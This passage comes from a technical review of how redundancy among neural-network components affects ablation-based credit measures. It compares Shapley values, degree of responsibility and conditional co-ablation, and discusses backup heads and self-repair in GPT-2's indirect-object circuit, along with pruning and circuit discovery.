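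Freezing can also give a false positive. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there. The victim would have survived if neither had acted. Yet if we hold the poisoning fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under all three definitions. A network could have the same structure if one head wrote in favour of the right answer and a later head cancelled whatever it wrote. Freezing the later head and ablating the earlier one could then destroy a behaviour that needs neither head. We can avoid this error by checking the ablation table, which would show that ablating both heads does no harm, so it makes sense to use the freezing test only on components that the table already shows to be redundant.

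Halpern's own solution is to exclude contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this fails in some cases where agents respond to one another's actions, and propose a definition that accounts for the conditions under which each agent acts. When they tested it on simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for the problems they had identified changed the players' total degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112%, depending on the measure.

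### Degree of responsibility

A cause can matter more or less, and Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for this. If a component is a cause of the behaviour, its degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the behaviour depends on that component. If it isn't a cause, the degree is 0. They use the older definition of a cause, which allows such changes. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1.

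In the OR game, ablating B1 changes the output only after one other change, the ablation of B2, so each component's degree is 1/2. In the AND game, ablating either component changes the output without any other change, so each component's degree is 1. This measure therefore distinguishes the two games, while the Shapley value gives the components the same credit in both.

For a monotone yes-or-no table, the degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal necessary set that contains the component. In the three-component example those sets are {A} and {B1, B2}, which gives these results:

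| Component | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Each in the OR game | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each in the AND game | 1 | 1/2 |
| A in the three-component example | 1 | 2/3 |
| B1 or B2 in the three-component example | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| A in the dual | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| B1 or B2 in the dual | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The measure also handles copies better in the running example. A keeps its degree of 1 however many copies of B there are, because the behaviour always fails without A. With ten copies of B, each has a degree of 1/10. These degrees aren't shares of a fixed total, since they add up to 1 in the OR game and 2 in the AND game. Chockler and Halpern suggest using them to check a system's tolerance of faults. A degree of 1/10 means that losing this component can make the behaviour fail only if at least nine others are lost too.

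The degree of responsibility can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption without the intermediate variables. With them, B2's degree under preemption is 0. B1's depends on which contingencies we accept. If we may hold w₂ at 0, the behaviour depends on B1 with no other changes, so B1's degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that this contingency may be unreasonable, because it requires Billy's perfectly aimed rock to miss even though Suzy hasn't thrown. If we exclude it, we have to remove B2 instead, and B1's degree is 1/2.

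Freezing B2 is easy in a network, so the case for excluding it is weaker. But a degree of 1 for B1 no longer means that the network fails without B1, and a degree of 0 for B2 would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what else could produce the behaviour. Both numbers describe a single run, and B2 might be active on some prompts and inactive on others. Chockler and Halpern's "degree of blame", which averages the degree of responsibility over possible situations, could summarise such a case. If B2 was an active duplicate on 60% of prompts and in reserve on the rest, its average would be 0.3, but some other combinations of roles would give the same average.

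A more serious weakness appears in the dual, where all three components have a degree of 1/2 even though A belongs to both minimal necessary sets, {A, B1} and {A, B2}, and each B belongs to only one. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this objection with a three-player example of the same form, and prefers a Shapley-based value that takes every such set into account. Triantafyllou and colleagues likewise argue that an agent's responsibility should reflect how many actual causes the agent is part of.

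*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* answers that the degree of responsibility is for comparing models, while the Shapley-based value is for comparing players within one model. This seems right for ablation. In any network, a degree of 1/2 means that one other component must be removed before this one matters, whereas a Shapley value of 1/2 could come from an OR or an AND. But someone who used the degree to rank the components of a single network would lose the difference between A and the B's.

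Halpern calls the definition "naive" and considers refining it by counting how many changes would make a component decisive. He cites experiments suggesting that people consider this number when they assign responsibility. For a monotone yes-or-no table, the obvious way to count gives the Banzhaf value, which is higher for A than for the B's in the dual but is the same for OR and AND.

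## What does redundancy look like in trained language models?

When researchers ablate an important component of a language model, the behaviour usually weakens less than the component's own output would suggest, because other components' contributions change. Researchers call this self-repair. It would be complete in a perfect OR but is usually partial in real models, and researchers disagree about whether the compensating components were inactive before the ablation or active all along.

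The first evidence came from IOI, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over from ablated name-movers. They also found negative name-movers, which make the correct name less likely, and speculated that these help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues reported that whole layers of Chinchilla 7B compensate for one another, and named this the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism, in what Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call the most systematic study to date. Part of the repair came from normalisation, which rescales the model's internal signal before the output, and part from small sets of late neurons that oppose a head's output but do so less when the head is ablated.

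### How close the IOI heads come to an OR

Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name-mover heads of GPT-2 small and the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues documented. On their prompts, the intact model's logit for the right name was 2.57 higher than its logit for the wrong name.

| Ablated heads | Sum of the drops from ablating each alone | Drop from ablating all together |
|---|---|---|
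| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the three name-movers causes a loss of only 0.28 logits, but ablating all eleven heads causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects. The first row also shows that the name-movers don't form an OR among themselves. If they did, ablating any one of them alone would cause no loss, and ablating all three would cause a much larger one.

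We can turn these numbers into an ablation table with two components, the name-movers as one block and the backups as the other, while the rest of the model runs normally:

| Intact blocks | Score in logits |
|---|---|
| neither | 1.27 |
| name-movers | 2.27 |
| backups | 2.29 |
| both | 2.57 |

The two blocks together contribute 1.30 logits, and either one alone contributes about 1 logit. In a perfect OR, either one alone would contribute the whole 1.30. The interaction is −0.72, compared with 0 for an ADDER and −1.30 for a perfect OR with the same total, so the blocks are a little over halfway from an ADDER to an OR. Almost half of the model's preference remains without either block, so other components also contribute.

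The two blocks have nearly equal Shapley values, 0.64 and 0.66. But in the intact model, the name-movers write 2.52 logits directly in favour of the right name, while the backups write 0.57. The near-equal credit reflects what each block can do when the other is missing and doesn't show this difference in their direct contributions.

### Finding backups by ablating twice

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a set of primary components that the researcher already knows about. It measures the effect of ablating each other component twice, once with the primary set intact and once with it ablated:

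score = (size of the effect with the primary set ablated) − (size of the effect with it intact)

To measure the size of a component's effect, the experimenter ablates the component and records how the logit of every possible next word changes. The size is the variance of those changes, with each word weighted by its probability in the intact model, so it is a squared quantity. Because this measure covers the whole output, the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer.

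If the output were a single number, we could square the effect. With component 1 as the primary set, component 2 would score 1 in the OR game, 0 in the ADDER game and −1 in the AND game. In the three-component example, supplying B1 as the primary set gives B2 a score of 1 and A a score of 0, because A has the same effect with and without B1. The method therefore finds B2, which the standalone and leave-one-out effects both missed. It would fail if there were a third copy of B, unless the researcher supplied two of the copies together.

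The change in a component's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set, including interactions with several primary components at once. Gong and colleagues prove this by expanding the joint effect into terms like the dividends described earlier. Because their method measures only the total, scoring the 141 other heads of GPT-2 small took 283 ablated passes over the prompts, whereas measuring only the pairwise interactions would have taken 567.

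The case for ablating twice rests on the proof, mentioned earlier, that a perfectly dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model. Let q be 1 if the primary path is intact and 0 if it isn't, and let b be the activation of a backup. Suppose the model's output in some direction is

q + (1 − q)b

The output is q + b − qb, which is the OR game. A third component, n, has no effect on it. When q is 1, changing b has no effect either, so b and n have the same ablation effect and the same gradient, and we can give them the same activation. Any score based only on those three measurements must then be the same for b and n, even though the output depends entirely on b when q is 0.

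The proof rules out only scores that use those three measurements for each component separately. Other measurements of the intact model identify the backup heads in the real IOI circuit quite well. Ranking heads by how closely their output sizes rise and fall with those of the name-movers gives an AUC of 0.93. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.) Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name gives 0.96, though this requires knowing what name-movers do.

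Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard attribution method applied to the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name-movers scored 0.758, because that ranking also favours heads that already mattered before the removal. The top eight heads on the conditional list included only four of the eight documented backups, but the documented list may not be complete. Gong and colleagues built a second list from measurements of the intact model alone, and it included two undocumented heads, 11.1 and 11.6.

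To check that the method wasn't just responding to damage, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name-movers in depth, damage to the IOI score and size of the overall change to the output. With these as the primary set, the average AUC fell to 0.40, worse than guessing, while the true set gave about 0.94 on the same held-out prompts. Mixing unrelated heads into the true set lowered the AUC gradually, to 0.92 with one unrelated head and 0.74 with four.

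The freezing test gives an idea of how much of the backups' contribution is held in reserve. With the name-movers ablated, freezing the eight documented backups at their intact outputs caused a further loss of 0.57 logits, while ablating them instead caused a further loss of 1.02. So a little over half of what the backups contribute after the name-movers are ablated comes from a change in their behaviour, and the rest comes from output they were already producing. This comparison is rough because the freeze applied only at the final word position, but it suggests that real backups are partly active duplicates and partly in reserve.

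The results on other models are weaker evidence of redundancy. In eight models from six families, with up to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads, which help continue a repeated sequence, along with the ten heads that scored highest on conditional co-ablation. In every model, this did more damage than using ten random heads instead, averaging 6.7 times as much across families. But a gradient-based method that uses only the intact model averaged 6.86 times as much. Heads that already matter in the intact model also add to the damage, so greater damage doesn't show that the ten heads were backups.

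A more direct test compared the scores with how much performance the model lost when each head was frozen after the primary set had been ablated. The rank correlation averaged 0.12 across four kinds of primary set and was positive in 11 of 12 experiments. The method therefore seems to detect a real effect outside its main benchmark, but it predicts only a little of the repair.

### Every ablation as a dose

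Ahmad and colleagues argue that in most of these cases, the components that seem to compensate for an ablated component already oppose its signal in the intact model. In their view, ablation removes the signal, so the opposition fades, and the experimenter mistakes this for repair.

To test this, they vary the signal instead of just switching it off. In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false, and each statement has a partner that differs in one fact and has the opposite answer. In each of four models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), they identify a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement removes 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

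They then define a dose scale for the core. A dose of +1 is its activation on the statement itself, −1 is its activation on the partner, and 0 is the midpoint. If m is the midpoint, Δ is the partner's activation minus the original one, and an experimenter sets the activation to v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Zero ablation can have opposite effects on two prompts. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Replacing either activation with their average, 3, gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses the original signal, and +1.5 on the false one, which strengthens it.

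At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure a later unit's contribution, E, by replacing its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement under the matching dose. If the preference for the right verdict falls, the unit was supporting it and E is positive. If the preference rises, E is negative. Their law says that between doses of −1 and +1, this contribution follows a straight line:

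E = own + gain × λ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. This contribution can differ between true and false statements, but the gain is the same for both. A unit with a negative gain is a counterweight, and one with a positive gain is a relay.

On true statements, one neuron in Gemma has an own contribution of −0.33 logits and a gain of −0.73, so the line puts its total contribution at −1.06 logits in the intact model. Removing the core's signal (a dose of 0) raises that contribution to −0.33, which improves the score by 0.73 logits but still counts against the right verdict. The contribution becomes positive when the dose falls below about −0.46 and reaches about 0.40 at a full reversal.

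Of 81 later units, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a gain reliably different from zero. Seven of the other 13 had gains near zero, and six narrowly missed the significance threshold. The ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or oppose words related to truth and falsity.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range. But joining the measured points on either side of each new dose gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error, and a curve through all three points gave about a sixth. The researchers acknowledge that the test shows the response is smooth and close to a line but doesn't rule out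 other smooth shapes. Beyond −1, the responses level off and the law fails.

A smooth curve doesn't rule out abrupt switching either. Each point averages hundreds of statements, so if a unit switched on at a different dose for each one, the average could still look almost straight.

### Ten heads after the name-movers

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on IOI, using name-movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers and can respond to those two heads.

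| Head | Role given by Ahmad and colleagues | Gain | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name-mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name-mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | negative name-mover | −0.035 | no |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no |
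| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7, which suppresses whichever word the model is about to predict, has nearly three times the gain of the five certified backups combined. The third name-mover, 10.0, also compensates for the other two name-movers, so primary and backup heads aren't sharply distinct.

Heads 10.6 and 10.1 hardly respond. Head 11.10's response is curved but becomes almost straight when the experimenters add 10.7 to the core, which suggests that 11.10 responds to the name-movers largely through 10.7. The count of seven also depends on the reference value chosen for each head. Under the convention used for the true-or-false task, all ten heads pass, though the predictions at new doses are less accurate.

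### Where the two accounts conflict

Both accounts could be partly right, as in this invented example. A name-mover M writes 4 logits in favour of the right name. A backup B writes 1 logit when M is intact and 3 when it isn't. A suppressor C subtracts 2 logits when M is intact and nothing otherwise.

| | M | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M intact | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| M ablated | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

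The total doesn't change, because B and C each compensate for 2 logits. If ablating M corresponds to a dose of 0 and the responses are linear in between, both have a gain of −2, so the dose law classifies both as counterweights. Conditional co-ablation separates them. Using squared effects on the total, B scores 3² − 1² = 8, while C scores 0² − 2² = −4 and ranks near the bottom. Gong and colleagues' method detects components that become more important after ablation, so it misses suppressors that stop subtracting.

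The real IOI circuit seems to contain both kinds of response. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three name-movers, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 logits, from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name-movers, rose slightly more, by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39.

The two papers conflict over what the backup heads do in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues say that compensating components already oppose the core there, and on IOI they describe the reported backup as the release of a coupling that was already active. But a negative gain shows only that a head contributes less when the core's signal is stronger, not that the head opposes the right answer. In Gong and colleagues' figures, the backups together contribute +0.57 logits in the intact model, so as a group they were already helping. "Releasing opposition" is therefore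 a poor description of the backups, though it fits head 10.7 well.

A perfectly dormant backup could also follow the dose law. If it supplies exactly what is missing, its contribution is 1 − λ, which is 0 in the intact model and 1 when the signal is gone. This is a straight line with an own contribution of 1 and a gain of −1. Ahmad and colleagues would call the gain a permanent feature of the network, and Gong and colleagues would call the head dormant, but no measurement of this head would distinguish the two descriptions.

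Gong and colleagues' own data also fit a straight line. They scaled down the name-movers' outputs in steps of 25% and measured the drop in logits from ablating a backup at each step. The average drop rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104 logits. This supports a graded response over a sudden switch, at least on average.

The results differ more sharply for head 10.6. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 logits when all three name-movers are ablated. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, it barely responds. But they changed the signal of only two name-movers, leaving the third, 10.0, free to compensate. The two groups also measured contributions differently, so the results may not contradict each other.

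Neither account works for backup heads 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as two of the name-movers and one layer before the third, so they can't receive any of the name-movers' outputs. Ablating the name-movers therefore can't change the outputs of these two heads, only how later components use them.

To decide between the accounts, an experimenter could run both tests on the same heads, weakening the signal of all three name-movers in very small steps, one prompt at a time, while freezing the negative name-movers to exclude their response. If the backups have a permanent gain, they should start to respond at the first step, and the size of that response should predict what happens under full ablation. If they switch on only when needed, they should do nothing until the signal falls below some level. Ahmad and colleagues accept that it would count against their account if a component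 with almost no coupling in the intact model activated under ablation.

### Repair shrinks in larger models

The experiments of Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, come closest to this test, though they don't address the dispute directly. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and split the result into parts:

harm = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

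The suppression term covers two heads per model that lower the logit of the predicted word, as head 10.7 does. The backup term covers changes in all other heads and MLP blocks, so it would also include any unidentified suppressor. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from the backup response and 0.32 from released suppression.

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, after ablations that removed similar amounts of direct contribution. All figures are in logits.

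| Model size | Contribution removed | Suppression released | Backup response | Harm to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.58 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair comes from released suppression, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect. In the next two sizes, nearly all of it comes from the backup response. All three models perform slightly better without the retrieval heads. In models with 2.8 billion parameters or more, removing these heads harms performance by more than half of the contribution removed.

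So the larger of these models are less redundant on this task than the smaller ones. This may not hold for other tasks or for models much larger than 12 billion parameters, and the results come from one trained model of each size. Heads in the larger models still respond. When Gupta and colleagues froze 34 responding heads in the largest model, the harm rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. They suggest that helpful and harmful responses may partly cancel.

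In the 1-billion-parameter model, the repair may have a substitute. One head accounted for most of the positive response, but freezing it added only 0.10 logits of harm. Freezing the two suppression heads as well brought the total added harm to 1.04 logits. The suppression heads may respond more when the first head can't respond.

Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads. The suppression heads became less negative, which suggests that they respond directly to the retrieval heads. The backup heads barely changed, although they had responded when the retrieval heads were ablated entirely, so they must react to other changes in the network. These results fit the counterweight account better for suppression heads than for backup heads, but the experiment wasn't designed to test whether the backup heads have a threshold.

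### What partial repair does to credit

Ablation tables of real language models can therefore be partly OR and partly ADDER, and sometimes they are neither. In the three smallest Pythia models, ablating the retrieval heads improved the score, so the group's leave-one-out effect was negative and their ablation tables can't be monotone. The earlier cautions about near-zero Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets apply to these models.

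The full table for the invented heads M, B and C shows how the averaging works:

| Intact heads | Score in logits |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| M | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 0 |
| M, B | 5 |
| M, C | 2 |
| B, C | 3 |
| M, B, C | 3 |

The Shapley values are 2 for M, 2 for B and −1 for C. M and B tie by coincidence, not because they are symmetric. Their equal credit and M's leave-one-out effect of zero both match an OR, but B's leave-one-out effect is 1, and in the intact network M writes four times as much as B.

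C's Shapley value of −1 averages cases where M is active and C subtracts 2 logits with cases where M is absent and C does nothing, so it understates C's effect by half whenever M is active. Pairwise interactions don't distinguish the two kinds of repair either. M has an interaction of −2 with both B and C, whether or not the third head is intact, even though B can replace some of M's effect and C only cancels it.

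If C subtracts 3 logits instead of 2 when M is intact, the intact network scores 2, and ablating M raises the score to 3. M's marginal contributions are 4 when it joins an empty network, 2 when it joins B, 1 when it joins C and −1 when it joins both. Their average, weighted by how often each case arises in a random order, is M's Shapley value of 1.5. An experimenter would conclude from the ablation that M hurts the model, but from the Shapley value that it helps. The results differ because ablation measures M's effect only in the intact network, while the Shapley value also includes cases in which M works without its suppressor, its backup or both.

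The chosen ablation method may also weaken two similar heads unequally. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses that average ablation would deliver to name-movers 9.6 and 9.9. The median was close to 0, the desired value, for both heads, but the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 for 40% of prompt pairs with head 9.6 and only 8% with head 9.9. The two heads' rows in an ablation table could therefore differ even if they did exactly the same job.

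## Which measure answers which research question?

A researcher's goal determines what they need to know about redundant components. Suppose a behaviour requires A and at least one of five copies of B. Someone who wants a smaller model can remove four copies, while someone who wants to stop the behaviour without changing A must remove all five. Both need to know how the copies behave as a group, which a separate score for each copy doesn't show.

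### Pruning a model

Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster while keeping its behaviour. Parts with low Shapley values are not always safe to remove together. By the formula for copies, A gets 5/6 and each of the five copies of B gets 1/30, or about 0.033. A researcher who removes everything below 0.05 therefore removes all five copies and destroys the behaviour, although removing any four would have been harmless.

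A cut-off of 0.03 has the opposite problem, because it keeps all five copies and saves nothing. Any symmetric rule gives interchangeable components equal scores, so a cut-off keeps either all of them or none. This includes Banzhaf values (1/32 for each copy) and leave-one-out effects (0 for each copy).

Zheng and Raskutti define the ideal selection as the smallest set that scores as well as the full set, which is also the right target for pruning. In this example, A and any one of the five copies form such a set. Keeping only the components whose individual removal lowers the score would leave just A, which scores 0 on its own.

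*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025) prunes networks that learn a separate function for each connection, and one of its options removes neurons whose Shapley value is below a threshold. The paper calculates the values one layer at a time, which changes the example. If A is in an earlier layer and stays intact during the calculation, the five copies form a plain OR and get 1/5 each, so a cut-off of 0.05 keeps them all. The cut-off would remove them all only if the layer had at least 21 copies.

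The remedy is to remeasure after each removal. Once four copies are gone, the leave-one-out effect of the fifth rises from 0 to 1, and pruning stops. A single pass over the six components takes one intact run and six ablated runs over the prompts. Recalculating Shapley values after each removal also works if the cut-off is high enough. As copies disappear, the value of each remaining copy rises from 1/30 to 1/20, 1/12, 1/6 and 1/2, so a cut-off of 0.2 leaves one copy.

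The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes researchers who followed this approach. They ablated each of the 48 attention heads in a six-layer transformer and found that 17 of the ablations substantially reduced performance. They then pruned the heads with the smallest effects step by step, re-evaluating the rest after each removal in case some had been compensating for others.

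Another approach screens out duplicates before ranking. *Unsupervised Features Ranking via Coalitional Game Theory for Categorical Data* (2022) repeatedly picks the feature with the highest Shapley value, after excluding any that share more than a set amount of information with those already picked. This suits features in a dataset but would miss a silent backup in a network, because the backup's output in the intact model shares no information with the component it could replace.

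### Finding a circuit

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the model's output by itself. Chen and colleagues call it complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. In the OR game, a circuit with only one of the two components is faithful but not complete, because the other component still produces the behaviour.

Noising part of a clean run shows what the behaviour needs, while denoising part of a corrupted run shows what is enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrated the difference in 2024 with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into the answer. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, but denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's restored activation already includes the head's contribution.

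They also expected noising to find many redundant components, because backups usually compensate for only part of the loss. They cite a figure of 70%, which would leave 30% of the loss visible. The IOI heads are harder to spot. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name-movers lowered the score by only about 11% of those heads' direct contribution in favour of the right name.

Chen and colleagues worked out what each test recovers when two inputs feed one receiver:

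| Gate | Noising finds | Denoising finds | Smallest faithful circuit | Smallest complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | both inputs | one or neither | both inputs | either input |
| OR | one or neither | both inputs | either input | both inputs |
| ADDER | both inputs | both inputs | both inputs | both inputs |

Noising finds either one input of an OR gate or neither, depending on the search. A greedy search discards whichever input it tries first and keeps the other. A gradient method misses both because it estimates each input's effect while the other is still in place.

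The last column holds only when each gate feeds the output directly. In the three-component example, removing the circuit {A, B1} destroys the behaviour because A is gone, so the circuit passes their completeness test without B2. Wang and colleagues' original definition is stricter, requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same components. If both lose B1, the circuit fails but the model doesn't, which shows that the circuit is missing B2.

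To find all the inputs, Chen and colleagues add the noising effect to the denoising effect and keep a connection if the sum is large enough. For two parallel inputs, these are the leave-one-out and standalone effects, so the sum is twice the Shapley value. The sum is 1 for each input of either an OR gate or an AND gate, so it detects both kinds of gate but doesn't distinguish them. To distinguish them, Chen and colleagues compare the circuit found by noising with the one found by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates.

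They tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including IOI. Removing the combined circuits did more damage than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. With 1,000 connections on IOI, noising-only circuits from EdgePruning differed from each other in about 90 more connections than the combined circuits did. For ACDC, a greedy method, the gap was about 22 connections. Some of the added stability with EdgePruning may come from averaging, because its combined version averages two separately trained results.

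The measured shares of each gate type reflect the search method as much as the model. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, whereas EdgePruning found mostly ADDER connections. Chen and colleagues also compare noising and denoising circuits of about equal size. If the sizes match exactly, the AND and OR counts must match too, because removing the shared connections leaves the same number in each circuit. Only the ADDER share can then provide information about the network.

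ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, while AND and OR gates had similar, smaller effects. Chen and colleagues calculate the effect per connection by dividing a gate's effect equally among its inputs. If a two-input gate has an effect of 0.8, each input gets 0.4. They suggest that EdgePruning drops many AND inputs because it evaluates each connection separately and measures only half of the gate's effect.

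Faithfulness scores are also unreliable for choosing between two circuits of the same size. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, scored circuits by how closely their output probabilities matched the intact model's, then tested how well they reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts. Across four discovery methods, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable, since a tiny change in probability can flip an answer. But restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, which suggests that the replacement values also bias the comparison towards some circuits. A researcher who kept {A, B1} over {A, B2} because of a slightly higher score might only have learned that B1 works better with artificial inputs.

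### Disabling a behaviour

To disable a behaviour, a researcher needs a set of components whose removal blocks every route to it, such as a minimal necessary set. Leave-one-out effects and Shapley values both understate the damage from removing all five copies together.

Other behaviours may also need A, even though it looks like the easier target. Li and Subramani tested how often this happens in five models on six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the units whose attribution scores ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set of units of the same size and composition.

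They then calculated the specificity gap, which is the difference between the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit and the average it lost when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. They ran everything with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Units | Method | Specificity gap, in points | Median share of an example's circuit in the task circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
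| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

Removing a circuit made of whole heads and blocks is a poor way to disable only one behaviour, because removing a task's own circuit damages it about as much as removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Like A, these components may be indispensable to the behaviour but are also used elsewhere.

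Neurons are a better target except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That may be because the known IOI circuit consists of attention heads, which the neuron-level analysis leaves intact. Few neurons recur from one example to the next. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

The low gap for heads and blocks doesn't show that the methods agree on which ones matter. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. RelP works in the denoising direction, so by Chen and colleagues' analysis, it should favour OR inputs over AND inputs. This could explain part of the mismatch, but the methods also calculate their gradients differently.

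To look for a substitute circuit, a researcher can remove the original and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, removing the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and rerunning the search on what was left. No new circuit scored above 0.0005, but the paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a larger or more spread-out backup.

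That result is encouraging for someone who wants to disable the behaviour, but it is weak evidence that the circuit has no replaceable parts. In the three-component example, removing {A, B1} leaves only B2, which does nothing without A. The second search would find nothing even though B2 is a perfect substitute for B1. To find B2, the researcher has to remove B1 but leave A in place.

### Dividing a total effect

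A researcher who wants to know how much of a score to attribute to each part of a network needs shares that add up to the whole, as Shapley values do. For Gong and colleagues' name-movers and backups, the Shapley values sum to the joint effect of 1.30 logits, while the leave-one-out effects sum to 0.58 and the standalone effects to 2.02.

The researcher should say which components the calculation included, and can use Owen values if those components fall into natural groups. The researcher also chooses which total to divide. The 1.30 logits are what the model would lose if both groups were removed. Someone asking which heads produced this answer should instead divide what the two groups write directly in the intact run, most of which comes from the name-movers.

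### Describing the algorithm

A description of the algorithm must state how the components combine, what each one computes and which are active in the intact run. The minimal sufficient sets or the interactions provide the first part, which here is "A and either B".

Chen and colleagues matched the gates they found on IOI to the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads. The inputs of an OR gate almost always had the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The inputs of an AND gate usually had different roles. For example, an induction head depended on both a duplicate-token head and a head that attends to the previous word. So in this circuit, an OR pattern tends to indicate that two parts do the same job, though the ablation scores alone can't establish that.

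Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching also leaves it unclear how components are connected. Component A might affect the output only through B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Path patching can distinguish these cases because it changes only what one component receives from another. The distinction matters for self-repair, where a suppressor that cancels a head's signal can look much like a backup.

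Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different circuits can implement the same algorithm. They gave five Pythia models a simple copying task and extracted separate circuits for common and rare words, 75 in all. The circuits had different connections, but connections found for one group of words generally helped with the others too. The connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

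If the differences had come mainly from two interchangeable connections, and each search had picked one at random, the core might have lost both and failed. The high figure suggests that most of the differing connections were surplus, or that the searches usually picked the same alternative. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing every circuit on every group of inputs before claiming separate mechanisms. Their test did detect a difference in small transformers they had trained to use two separate rules.

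### A minimal report for a suspected pair

| Task | What the researcher must know | Suitable measure | What misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | one small set that is enough | ablation, with new measurements after each removal | a cut-off on scores from the full model |
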